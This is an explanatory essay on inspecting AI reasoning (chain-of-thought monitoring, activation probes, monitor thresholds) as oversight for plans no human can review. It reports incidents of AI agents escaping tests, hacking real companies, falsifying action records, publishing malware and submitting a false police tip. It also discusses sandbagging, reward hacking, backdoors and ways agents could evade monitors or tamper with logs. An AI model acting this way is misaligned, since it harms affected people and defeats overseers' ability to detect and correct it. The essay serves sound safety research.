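# Inspecting an AI's cognition as a substitute for judging its plans

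## Why inspect an AI's thinking instead of its plan?

Inspecting an AI's cognition means examining how it reaches a decision rather than the decision itself. AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, have proposed it as a safeguard for tasks where no human can evaluate the AI's plan. An operator would search the system's reasoning for signs that the AI means to deceive people or has a goal nobody approved, and would carry out the plan if they found none. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* calls for research into whether one form of this, reading the text in which a model reasons, can become a "load-bearing control layer" for future systems.

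Suppose the operator of a national power grid asks an AI to rewrite the software that balances supply and demand. The AI returns eleven million lines of code and a schedule for switching the substations over in stages. In simulation, the new software cuts losses by a fifth. But it relies on control methods that no engineer has seen before, and a large team would need a decade to read it all. The code may contain an honest mistake, or a routine that keeps the AI's access to the grid open after the handover.

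The operator never asked for that routine and would reject it if they knew about it, so keeping access is an *unsanctioned subgoal*, an intermediate aim that the AI pursues without authority. If the AI labels the routine a diagnostic tool but internally represents it as something else, it also has *deceptive intent*, the aim of making its overseers believe something it represents as false. Inspectors look for these two things in the AI's cognition, but they don't look for honest mistakes, at least not directly.

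Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, has asked what could justify an operator's confidence at the moment of launch. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system at least as capable as people across most kinds of work, about to take an action on which the future of humanity depends. He would accept better than even odds instead of proof, as long as the operator can explain where the odds come from. He sorts the possible explanations into three groups.

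One approach is to judge the output, by reviewing the plan or predicting its results so precisely that the AI's motives stop mattering. A bridge design that passes every load calculation is a good design whatever its designer's motives. For the grid, this takes reviewers who can work out how millions of lines of code will interact with turbines, storms and electricity markets. Soares adds a difficulty unrelated to length, which is that real plans branch. The AI will convert some substations, see how the grid responds, and then decide what to do next. Nobody can review branches that the AI has not yet written, so an operator who approves such a plan is mostly approving the AI's future judgement, and that calls for some knowledge of how it thinks.

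An operator might also rely on precedent, for example if the AI has rewritten the control software of fifty factories without incident. That requires a long record of similar tasks and some reason to believe they are similar in the ways that matter, which is hard to get for a national grid because there is only one. Soares thinks that an AI clever enough for the real task can probably tell it apart from the rehearsals, and a badly motivated AI has every reason to behave well in rehearsal.

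The remaining option is to understand the AI's cognition. The operator may not know what the AI will do, but knows how it arrived at the plan, including which options it searched and what it weighed, and is confident that harming people never figured in it. Some researchers call this cognition-based oversight. It appeals because the operator doesn't need to match the AI at grid engineering. The operator does need a reliable way to see the AI's reasoning, and Soares doubts that anyone will have one in time, because developers train these systems instead of designing their thoughts and have little grasp of what training produces. Still, he regards his case against this approach as weaker than his case against the other two. He also observes that many actual proposals are hybrids, in which people trust a tool for reading cognition because it worked when they tried it before, so their trust in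 the tool still rests on precedent.

### Can people judge the plan after all?

If people can judge an AI's plan by examining it, most of the reason to inspect its thinking disappears. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI published on MIRI's website, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that they cannot. He writes in item 29 that an AGI's output takes effect through the real world, which is vast and which people only partly understand, so inspecting the output cannot show whether the effects will be good.

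Item 30 is stronger. It concerns what Yudkowsky calls a pivotal act, an action powerful enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. If people cannot already perform such an act, the AI must have worked out something about the world that they do not know, at a minimum that this sequence of actions leads to that result. People then don't know enough to trace everything the sequence will do. If they could foresee all the effects of an AI's actions, the AI would be much weaker than they are in that domain. Yudkowsky concludes that no output is both checkable by humans and powerful enough to save the world. Elsewhere in the list he compares this to thirteenth-century people seeing the correct design of an air conditioner and still not being able to tell why the air comes out cold.

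Taken alone, item 29 seems to prove too much. People approve drugs and dams whose effects also run through a half-understood world, using trials, safety margins and corrections. Yudkowsky would answer that those institutions learn from their failures, whereas a failed pivotal act leaves nobody alive to learn. A grid failure would fall between these cases. A national blackout would kill people, but engineers could restart the system unless the AI had used its access to prevent them. The grid operator does not need item 30, which is only about pivotal acts, because it is enough that these reviewers cannot judge this plan.

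Yudkowsky's older writing treated the problem as one to be solved. *Safe plan identification and verification*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia to which he contributed much of the alignment material, concerns a "Task AGI", a system that carries out limited jobs for a user. The user must give it enough examples, answers and instructions that (a) the AI can identify outcomes in which the job is done, (b) it can produce an acceptable plan for reaching one of them without bad side effects, and (c) the user can verify, through further questions, that the plan is acceptable. For the grid, part (a) means knowing what counts as a working power supply, and part (b) rules out stabilising the network by cutting off a remote province. Part (c) is the difficult part, because the user checks the plan by questioning the system that wrote it, and can rely on the check only as far as the system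 answers honestly.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the training of language models on human feedback, thinks Yudkowsky's claim is probably wrong and clearly overconfident. In his experience of research and development, checking work is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. A mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important new idea without being able to come up with one. Verifying that quantum mechanics explains the observations is easier than inventing it. Someone who receives a new computer chip can run it to see whether it works. For software, Christiano adds the conditions that the reviewer should be able to use the program, get clear explanations of what its authors did and why, and have them write good tests.

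Critics have raised two objections. The first is that in many fields the hard part is knowing which questions to ask, and a person who lacks the expertise to do the work often lacks the expertise to ask them. Someone who hires a programmer can see that the program runs, but may never think to ask whether anyone else will be able to modify it. The second is that an error an adversary has tried to hide might go unnoticed for longer than an honest one. Mathematicians accepted Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four colour theorem for eleven years, even though it contained an honest error.

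In the adversarial case, Christiano grants that someone could set out to build a chip that looks useful but isn't, though he thinks this is much harder than building a useful one. But he argues that a third party can then point out the flaw, and that recognising a sound argument that the chip is useless is again easier than designing the deceptive chip. If AI systems act as the third party, the human can evaluate a criticism of forty lines instead of evaluating all eleven million. This reply to item 29 works to the extent that the flaw fits in a short criticism, that the critic can find it, and that the critic will report it.

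*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, an essay by a researcher more pessimistic than Christiano, identifies the ease of verification as the main difference between their views. According to the essay, if the researcher changed that one belief, most of their other views would shift to match Christiano's. At least one reader objected that this makes Christiano sound more optimistic than he is, since he thinks it is hard, for example, to verify whether someone is good at their job. The two sides disagree about how far checking extends as AI systems grow more capable, and whether it extends to plans like the grid rewrite. Nobody in the dispute holds that all plans can be checked or that none can.

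### Where a checker already exists

Some AI outputs are well beyond what people could have produced but still don't require inspecting anyone's thinking. PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) presents one. A research system built by the company PSI (Physical Superintelligence) found the proof in November 2026, running copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The conjecture concerns polynomials of degree *d* in any number of yes-or-no variables, with values between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial's value varies appreciably from input to input, then some variable has an influence of at least 1/poly(*d*), where influence measures how much flipping that variable changes the value. This bound doesn't depend on the number of variables. As Aaronson explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), it follows that quantum computers have at most a polynomial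 advantage over ordinary ones in how much of the input they must read to answer yes-or-no questions on most inputs.

PSI published the proof with a complete formalization in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of logic. Even a malicious AI could not get a false theorem past Lean without finding a bug in it. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture they care about, but that is a far smaller job than following the proof. It is also more reliable than the old method, which could miss errors. Aaronson recalls blogging in 2019 about an attempted solution that turned out to be fallacious.

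No comparable check exists for the grid. Engineers can prove mathematical facts about software, and they do so for small critical components. But to prove the whole rewrite safe, someone would have to define "safe" in formal language, including every side effect the operator would object to, and programmers often find that specifying what a program should do takes as much work as writing it. The proof would also need a mathematical model of the grid. If a substation's wiring differs from its drawings, even a flawless proof about the code won't protect the grid. The best reason to take inspection seriously, whatever its faults, is that actions are harder to check than arguments.

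### What there is to inspect

The AI systems in question are neural networks, long chains of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the weights through a huge number of small corrections. At first, these corrections make the network better at predicting the next word in a large body of text, which produces a language model. Developers then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. When the score depends only on the result, two models with equal scores may reason quite differently.

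People have three routes to that reasoning.

The easiest way to inspect an AI's thinking is to read it. Current reasoning models write a *chain of thought* (CoT), which is text for their own use, before and between their answers and actions. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, likens it to a scratch pad on which the model writes notes to itself. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, recommends searching the CoT for intent to misbehave, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour will go undetected. Developers have this option partly by luck. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk that presents the same case, points out that capable AI might well have arrived without readable reasoning, which would have left overseers with only its behaviour to judge.

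A harder approach is to examine the network's internal activity. As a network processes an input, it computes a huge number of intermediate values, called *activations*. Developers can record all of them, but working out what they mean is difficult. Any technique that uses activations or weights is a *white-box method*. A common one is the *probe*, a small classifier trained on labelled examples to detect a single property in the activations, such as whether a statement is deceptive.

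Engineers could instead design the system from the start so that its goals and plans are stored in parts people can read. Nobody would then have to decipher a finished network, but it is unclear whether such a system could do the work that makes the AI worth having.

There is too much material for people to read it all, so a *monitor*, usually another AI model, does most of the reading. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the British government, describes the typical arrangement, in which one advanced AI reviews another's actions and the reasoning behind them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) notes that a monitor may see the actions, the chain of thought or both. A monitor can also be weaker than the model it watches. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that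 weak monitors catch more of a strong model's misbehaviour when they have more computing time, and still more when they can read its chain of thought. This result matters for the grid, where the overseers are assumed to be less capable than the AI.

How well monitoring works depends on the watched system as well as the monitor. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines *monitorability* as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The term therefore covers more than cognition, as OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also notes. That paper adds that OpenAI has so far relied on the chain of thought as well as other evidence.

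A monitor's *detection rate* is the share of real misbehaviour it flags, and its *false alarm rate* is the share of innocent cases it flags. Making a monitor more suspicious raises both. Suppose a company runs 100,000 AI tasks a day, ten of which involve misbehaviour, and its monitor has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%. On an average day, the monitor catches nine cases of misbehaviour and also flags about 1,000 innocent tasks that somebody has to look into.

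Misses matter more for a single major decision. If the grid operator initially sees a 1 in 10 chance that the AI has an unsanctioned subgoal, a clean report from that same monitor lowers the chance to about 1 in 90. If the detection rate is really 50%, the chance falls only to about 1 in 19. The operator has to estimate the detection rate from tests on other cases, quite possibly on other models.

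Inspection can also happen at different times. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* distinguishes between *auditing* a model for worrying tendencies before deployment, *monitoring* its behaviour during use, and investigating incidents afterwards. Auditors can take weeks and try thousands of artificial situations, but the model may recognise a test and adjust its behaviour. Monitors see the real task, but may have only moments to stop the AI. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes layered monitoring that starts with probes on activations, followed by an AI reviewer, further AI investigation and finally a human response. The grid operator could use both methods, auditing the AI before accepting its code and monitoring it as each substation switches over. Investigating a blackout afterwards might explain what went wrong, but it would come too late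 to help in deciding whether to begin the switchover.

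## What could inspection catch, and what would it miss?

The case for inspecting an AI's thinking is that a revealing thought can be much shorter than the plan it concerns. The grid plan is far too long to review, but the thought "the reviewers must not notice this" is six words. An inspector who finds that thought doesn't have to understand or even locate the code it refers to before concluding that the operator should not run the software.

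There is some reason to expect such thoughts, because an AI that hides a routine has more to keep track of than one that doesn't. It has to represent what the routine is for, what reviewers will think it is for, and which of its own choices might reveal the difference. If it has labelled the routine a diagnostic tool, it must keep to that story in the documentation, in the tests and in its answers to questions. Honest engineering doesn't require this extra work, which concerns people and their beliefs, a subject inspectors understand much better than the new control methods.

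The argument weakens when the concealment is itself technical. Suppose the AI has worked out that the operator's simulator ignores any event shorter than a fiftieth of a second, and reasons only that the routine should "stay in the fast range". Someone would have to know the simulator well to see that this means "where nobody will look". The thought is still short, but understanding it takes some of the expertise that inspection was meant to make unnecessary. Inspection therefore helps most when the AI thinks about its overseers in words they would use themselves.

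### What would leave a trace

Deceptive intent is the clearest target for inspection. In written reasoning, it would look like a plan to influence what someone believes, such as a note to file the routine under diagnostics because the review team rarely opens that folder. When the AI writes that the routine collects fault data, an inspector would check whether its activations resemble those that accompany statements it represents as false. An AI writing dialogue for a lying character might produce similar activations, so the inspector also has to establish that the AI is trying to make someone believe the statement.

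An AI can pursue an unsanctioned subgoal without lying. It may reason that it will do a better job if it keeps its access to the grid, and then write code to keep it. An inspector would look for a step that serves nothing the operator asked for. Anthropic's alignment researchers have collected case studies in which models altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript or coached a human, and in some of them the model had a motive of its own, such as protecting another model. Goals like these are harder to find in activations, because each probe covers a single property and nobody has a list of every goal an AI might form.

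The new software's low losses in simulation could come from reward hacking. If the simulator leaves out the losses in old transformers, the AI can get an excellent score by sending power through them. Its reasoning would then focus more on the test than on the task, including what the scorer measures and whether it checks the transformers. Its activations would also represent the scorer at moments when the AI should only be choosing a route for the power.

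Inspection is perhaps most useful against deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, because no test of the output can distinguish it from inability. Suppose an operator asks an AI to search its own code for faults, and it finds nine but reports only three. The other six may appear in its chain of thought. If they don't, its activations may still differ between the lines it recognises as faulty and the lines it doesn't.

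Inspectors want to know when an AI recognises a test, even though this isn't misconduct, because it affects how they should interpret the rest of the evidence. An AI that writes "this substation is obviously simulated" and then behaves perfectly has shown how it behaves in simulations, but it might behave differently if it believed the substation was real. Inspectors could use a probe to look for the same recognition in the activations of a model that doesn't mention it.

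An AI can also mislead by leaving things out. Suppose it works out that the switchover will leave one hospital without a backup supply for two nights, judges this acceptable, and omits it from a report in which every sentence is true. A monitor that can read the chain of thought can catch the omission by comparing it with the report. An inspector who has only the activations would first have to think of asking about hospitals.

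Jordan Taylor of AISI says overseers can usually catch current systems deliberately doing something bad, either by reading their reasoning or because the systems admit to it. But *Loss of Oversight*, the AISI report Taylor was introducing, warns that much of this depends on properties of today's models that are likely to erode.

### What would leave none

In every case so far, the AI knows about the thing the inspector is looking for, but an AI that makes an honest mistake doesn't know it is wrong. Anyone who could have read Alfred Kempe's mind in 1879 would have found that he sincerely believed his flawed proof of the four colour theorem. Similarly, if the grid AI has misjudged how quickly turbines respond in cold weather, its reasoning will contain a false number that it confidently believes and uses in good faith. An inspector who could recognise the number as false would be judging the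 plan itself. An AI can also fail without pursuing any consistent aim. *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study listed on Anthropic's alignment blog in early 2026, examines whether AI systems will fail by pursuing goals that people did not intend or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. To the extent that they fail in the second way, a search for bad intentions would miss the problem.

The AI may also cause harm it never thought about, even if all its beliefs are correct. For example, the new software might change electricity prices from minute to minute and bankrupt the small suppliers who can't keep up. If the AI gave no thought to suppliers, inspectors wouldn't find even a false belief about them.

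Inspection could also miss goals that the AI wrongly believes its operator has approved. The AI might keep its access because it sincerely assumes the operator will want it available to repair faults, and say so in its reasoning with no sign of deception. Something close to this has happened. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of hacking skill. The instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. One model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company. It assumed that the company was part of the exercise, because it could reach the company's systems and the exercise's fictional target had a similar name, and it almost never questioned this assumption.

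A monitor that searches only for deceit would have nothing to flag there. One that also searches for recklessness might do better. Anthropic later tried new chain-of-thought monitors on the incidents, and they caught this one. So the size of this blind spot depends partly on what people set the monitor to look for.

The same monitors would have missed the worst of the four. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, while insisting throughout its reasoning that it was in a simulation. The monitor accepted this reasoning and concluded that nobody was being harmed. Anthropic then reran the model from points in the middle of the incident, with the evidence edited to make the real internet easier to recognise. The model acknowledged possible harm more readily but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Its professed belief does not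 seem to have driven its behaviour. Analyses of its activations gave weak evidence that some of its statements were more confident than its internal state. This is hard to classify as a mistake or a lie, and an inspector equipped to find lies could easily miss it.

A model may also have dispositions that it is unaware of. Taylor considers these much harder to catch than deliberate misbehaviour, and gives backdoors as one example. A backdoor is a response that training has attached to a rare trigger. An AI with one might write weak password checks whenever a certain manufacturer's name appears in the file, without representing any reason for doing so. Soares argues in his essay *Deep Deceptiveness* that even deception could arise from steps of thought that don't look deceptive individually.

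Finally, the harm may not be in any one train of thought. Forty copies of the grid AI could each write one module with a small, sensible provision for remote maintenance, and together these provisions could amount to control of the network. If each copy's reasoning is slightly suspicious, it helps to combine the suspicions. If forty modules each have an independent 2% chance of containing something bad, there is a 55% chance that at least one does. A monitor that checks each module separately and raises an alarm at 10% would pass them all. If each copy's reasoning is entirely innocent, there is no suspicion to combine, and somebody has to work out what the modules do together. Taylor lists detecting such diffuse patterns among the neglected problems of oversight.

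### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside investigators examine the incident: two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' chains of thought.

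In the test, each agent had to break into a practice target through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of secret data as proof. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Roughly 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly hoping to learn how the scoring worked.

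An inspector reading the agents' reasoning would have found unsanctioned subgoals, reward hacking and an intent to deceive, all in plain English. According to METR, the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined in because they expected the results to be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers. They also believed, wrongly, that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions to check whether they had obtained the data legitimately, so they discussed how to falsify the record. "Our fake could be detailed enough," one of them reasoned. In the cases METR saw, the agents meant to fool the scorer and not people.

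The agents showed no interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that the agents may have learned not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries to avoid training on it. As a result, the reasoning was in some places more trustworthy than the record of actions. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent made that record show something other than what it did. The falsifications METR noticed were small trials, but it could not rule out that it had missed more elaborate ones.

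Nobody acted on any of this in time, though OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier chances to do so. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alarm about network traffic. Responders traced it to agents in the same kind of test, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. In early July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found, and resumed testing on July 7. The break-in at Hugging Face happened between July 11 and July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side on July 19.

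The alarms in June and early July came from network traffic and a crashed service, even though the agents were writing down what they were doing. OpenAI had run the tests without the automated review it uses in its products, which it believes would have flagged the attack as unsafe. It now plans to do more chain-of-thought monitoring, which would probably have helped a great deal. But the investigators' experience suggests that reading at this scale is difficult. They spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits, and the transcripts were so long that they had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for most of the analysis. Their automated search for falsified records missed several cases they already knew of from other sources.

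### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unwanted actions that Claude models took on real websites, some of them run by American government agencies, during tests and internal use. The models exploited a basic software flaw, got around restrictions on paid data and on their own browsing tool, and submitted a sensitive form. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal and the behaviour much less severe than the break-ins it had already reported.

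Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model came to a page about an unsolved homicide and used a Philadelphia police form to submit a tip, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model never to enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

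The tip contains a plain falsehood, but the model may not have meant anyone to believe it. A model whose job is to invent sample tasks might treat a witness statement as sample text and a police form as one more form to practise on. Its reasoning would then contain no plan to mislead the police, and the case would belong with those in which an AI wrongly thinks its goal is sanctioned. Even without seeing the reasoning, anyone who compared the tip with the page could have seen that the model had made up the sighting.

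Nobody noticed the tip for ten weeks. The notification went into the police department's spam folder, and Anthropic came across the tip in its own test logs on September 28, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had already begun to add monitoring after the break-ins. Its August report, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, describes a classifier that blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test environment before the action runs, and alerts a person.

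Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the systems can do. The immediate failure in Philadelphia and at Hugging Face was simpler, because the evidence was in logs that nobody had read closely enough. Reading them sooner would be a large improvement, but it would not show that inspection works against an AI that expects to be read and adjusts what it writes.

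### What is a catch worth?

If a monitor finds the incriminating sentence in the grid AI's reasoning, the operator can refuse the software and may avoid a disaster. But the operator still has no new software and no AI it trusts to write any.

Yudkowsky makes this point on a larger scale in item 26 of *AGI Ruin*. He argues that even if researchers could see inside an AI while it was still too weak to kill everyone, knowing that it planned to do so would not tell them how to build a stronger one without such a plan. A careful company would decline to run its system, and a less careful one would destroy the world a couple of years later.

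The less careful company matters only where developers are racing to build something that could end the world. A grid operator is not in that race, and a well-founded refusal is worth a lot to it. The claim that diagnosis doesn't supply a cure applies more widely, and Anthropic's experience with Mythos 5 partly supports it. Researchers found that the model tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. They looked through its training for the source of this tendency and could not identify a single cause, but they did find that adding more alignment training environments reduced it on a separate test. In a reconstruction of the kind of test that had gone wrong, two newer models took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the reconstruction really was a simulation and the models said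 so before acting.

Catching the misbehaviour gave the researchers something to measure and reduce, which is more than item 26 would lead us to expect. But a system with a 30% rate of severe misbehaviour should not be given control of a national grid, and retraining a model on what inspectors catch can also teach it to hide its misbehaviour better.

Evidence from inspection also has to persuade people who did not gather it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an investigator in the Hugging Face case, argued in 2025 that evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioural to convince others. He doubted that methods which look inside a model could make the case when the model has not visibly done anything wrong. In the grid example, suppose engineers tell the operator's board that they want to abandon a plan worth billions because a probe gave a high reading for deception. The board will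 ask how often the probe is wrong, and whether the AI might merely have been thinking about deception, perhaps while checking the code for other people's tricks. If the engineers had instead caught the AI installing a hidden routine in a test, they could have it do so again in front of the board.

*Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor and four co-authors, draws on interviews with 25 experts and ranks the chain of thought among the most compelling evidence for convincing decision-makers that they need to act. This conflicts with Greenblatt's view less than it first appears to, because his doubts apply most strongly to evidence that only a specialist can interpret. A board member can understand "the reviewers must not notice this" without training. At Hugging Face, the break-in made the matter impossible to ignore, and the agents' written reasoning showed outsiders that the agents had known they were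 exceeding their task.

Reasoning can persuade people and still be wrong. When Anthropic first disclosed three of its break-ins in July, it described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, largely because Claude kept referring to the internet as a simulation. In September it acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said they were. People at the company had read the chain of thought and judged the model too favourably. Judging too favourably is the more dangerous error for the grid operator, because the proposal is to run the plan when the reasoning looks clean.

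## How much does an AI's written reasoning reveal?

A clean chain of thought counts in an AI's favour only if an AI with something to hide would probably have written some of it down. We can expect this because current models cannot reason at length without writing, and because training does not directly push them to censor what they write if developers reward only results. Neither reason applies to every kind of misbehaviour.

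### Why long reasoning has to be written

Nearly all leading models are transformers, neural networks that read and write text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. To choose each new token, a transformer runs its input through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer works on the results of the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens. The upper layers' results can reach the lower layers only through the token the model writes, which then becomes part of its input.

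The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a model can take in sequence without writing. If there are 100 layers and each performs one step, the limit is 100 steps, however long the prompt. If the model writes 1,000 tokens, the sequence can run to 100,000 steps. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* describes the text as the model's working memory.

The limit applies to the number of steps that depend on one another, not to the total work, since a single layer does a huge amount of arithmetic at once. Recognising a faulty line of code may take only a few layers. It probably takes far more layers to work out how reviewers, testers and a security scanner will respond to a hidden routine, and to adjust the routine until none of them flags it.

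People can read this working memory only because models use words in their ordinary senses. The architecture doesn't guarantee this, and a model could in principle give "turbine" a private meaning. So far, though, training on human text has left models with a strong habit of writing as people do. The paper's signatories call the combination the externalized reasoning property: on hard enough tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it.

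Text that a model needs for its reasoning can still mislead readers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) examines models that solve school mathematics problems correctly while writing invalid derivations. Their accuracy collapsed only when the problems got large, which is consistent with the idea that long reasoning needs the text. A monitor reading these derivations would have misunderstood how the models got their answers, even though the models had no reason to deceive anyone.

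The argument also doesn't establish which part of the reasoning will be written down. The grid AI might write three hundred pages about turbines, all of them necessary, while its decision to leave a port open happens only in its activations.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* distinguishes a model's *necessity* to think out loud from its *propensity* to do so. Necessity applies to misbehaviour that takes long planning, such as sabotage spread over many files with a consistent cover story, or an AI copying itself to an outside server unnoticed. A model would have to write down some of such a plan even if secrecy would help it succeed. Models often write down simpler misbehaviour too, such as giving a wrong answer on purpose or keeping a password that the operator forgot to revoke, but this is only a propensity. They have written "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and one wrote that it was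 transferring money because a website had told it to. They could have done the same things silently, so a monitor can catch such cases only when the model happens to write its reasoning down.

Emmons and colleagues tested the necessity argument in 2025 by asking models to evade a monitor. Duzan and Stickland (2026) report in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* that the models succeeded only when they got detailed evasion strategies or repeated attempts. That is encouraging for the grid operator, but it doesn't show whether the worst harms need long reasoning. The signatories think many of them do, especially those that require planning ahead and avoiding detection. They add that some dangerous actions won't, particularly as people give AI systems more high-stakes work. For example, an AI that already controls the substations can cause a blackout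 with one command.

The boundary between the two categories also varies with a model's *no-CoT capability*, which is how hard a problem it can solve without writing any reasoning. OpenAI expects changes in this and other properties to make more intelligent models harder to monitor.

### Why a model might leave the evidence in

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recalls that the company became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of models that form their own chains of thought. The second reason to trust written reasoning comes from how this training works.

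Suppose that during training a model twice writes a program to control a turbine, and both programs pass the tests. In one attempt it writes in its chain of thought, "The tests never check cold starts, so I'll skip that case." In the other it skips the case without comment. If the developers score only the test results, both attempts earn the same reward, so training doesn't discourage the model from writing down what it skipped. But if the model admitted the omission in its answer to the user, anyone scoring that answer would probably mark it down, and training would teach the model to stop admitting it.

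OpenAI compares the chain of thought to a private space where the model, like a person, can think anything without being punished for it. It adds that training favours reasoning that helps the model reach a high-scoring answer, so the text should consist largely of thoughts the model uses.

This argument has a gap, because a model with no reason to hide a thought may still have no reason to write it down. If writing the thought down doesn't help the model, training does nothing to keep it in the reasoning. Training may also affect the reasoning indirectly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that largely the same weights may produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training answers to look good may make the reasoning look good too. And a model could learn from its prompt or its training data that people read its reasoning, and conceal its plans for reasons of its own.

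The Hugging Face agents fit the optimistic account, and METR tentatively explained their openness in much the same way. However, their case is evidence about agents that did not try to hide their thoughts. Operators worry about agents that do try, and only those agents' need for working memory offers much protection against this.

### From transcript to human review

A monitoring system for the grid AI would start by recording a transcript of the operator's instructions, the AI's reasoning, every command it runs and what each command returns. A second AI, the monitor, receives the transcript and a description of what to look for, then gives the transcript a suspicion score, for example from 0 for honest work to 1 for clear misconduct.

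The operator has to choose the score at which the monitor raises a flag. In *A False Average*, Shiromani and Richter (2026) ran their monitor on honest solutions to coding tasks and set the threshold at the score that 95% of the solutions stayed below. This should produce a false alarm on one honest task in twenty, but their main monitor flagged about one in twelve.

A flag can trigger an automatic response, such as blocking the command or having the AI try again, or it can send the transcript to a person. Even a monitor with many false alarms is useful if retrying is easy, but not if an engineer must read four hundred pages for every flag.

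An OpenAI agent recently used DNS, the internet's address system, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI didn't stop the run for another two and a half hours. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) cites the case as a sign that misbehaviour is much easier to notice when agents leave evidence in their reasoning and logs. The response was quicker than the one to the Hugging Face attack, but it would still be much too slow for a power grid. A switching command takes effect in seconds, so the monitor would have to approve such commands before they ran.

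Rein, who works at METR, also warns that an agent may be able to attack the monitoring system. An agent that can edit its own log, or write text that makes the log display incorrectly, can hide incriminating reasoning instead of having to avoid it. He therefore argues that developers should treat everything an agent writes as untrusted, and protect the recording and display systems as they would any security-critical system.

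The operator may not even get the full reasoning. Duzan and Stickland found that the interface for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models returned only a summary of the model's thinking, so a customer's own monitor could not read the original. A grid operator that buys its AI from a developer might have to negotiate for the full text or rely on the developer's monitor.

### How well do monitors do?

The broadest measurements come from *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published in December 2025. They ran 13 evaluations of three kinds, covering 24 environments.

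In an *intervention* test, the researchers change something in the model's input and see whether the monitor can tell that this altered the model's behaviour. They might add a hint to a question and have the monitor judge from the reasoning whether the model relied on it. A *process* test uses tasks that can be solved in only a few ways, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of two theorems. Experts list the ways, and the monitor has to identify which one the model used. In an *outcome-property* test, the monitor uses the model's reasoning or actions to predict a fact about the output that the researchers can establish independently, such as whether a program cheats its tests.

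They score monitors with a metric called g-mean², which multiplies the share of real cases that the monitor flags by the share of innocent cases that it leaves alone:

g-mean² = detection rate × (1 − false alarm rate)

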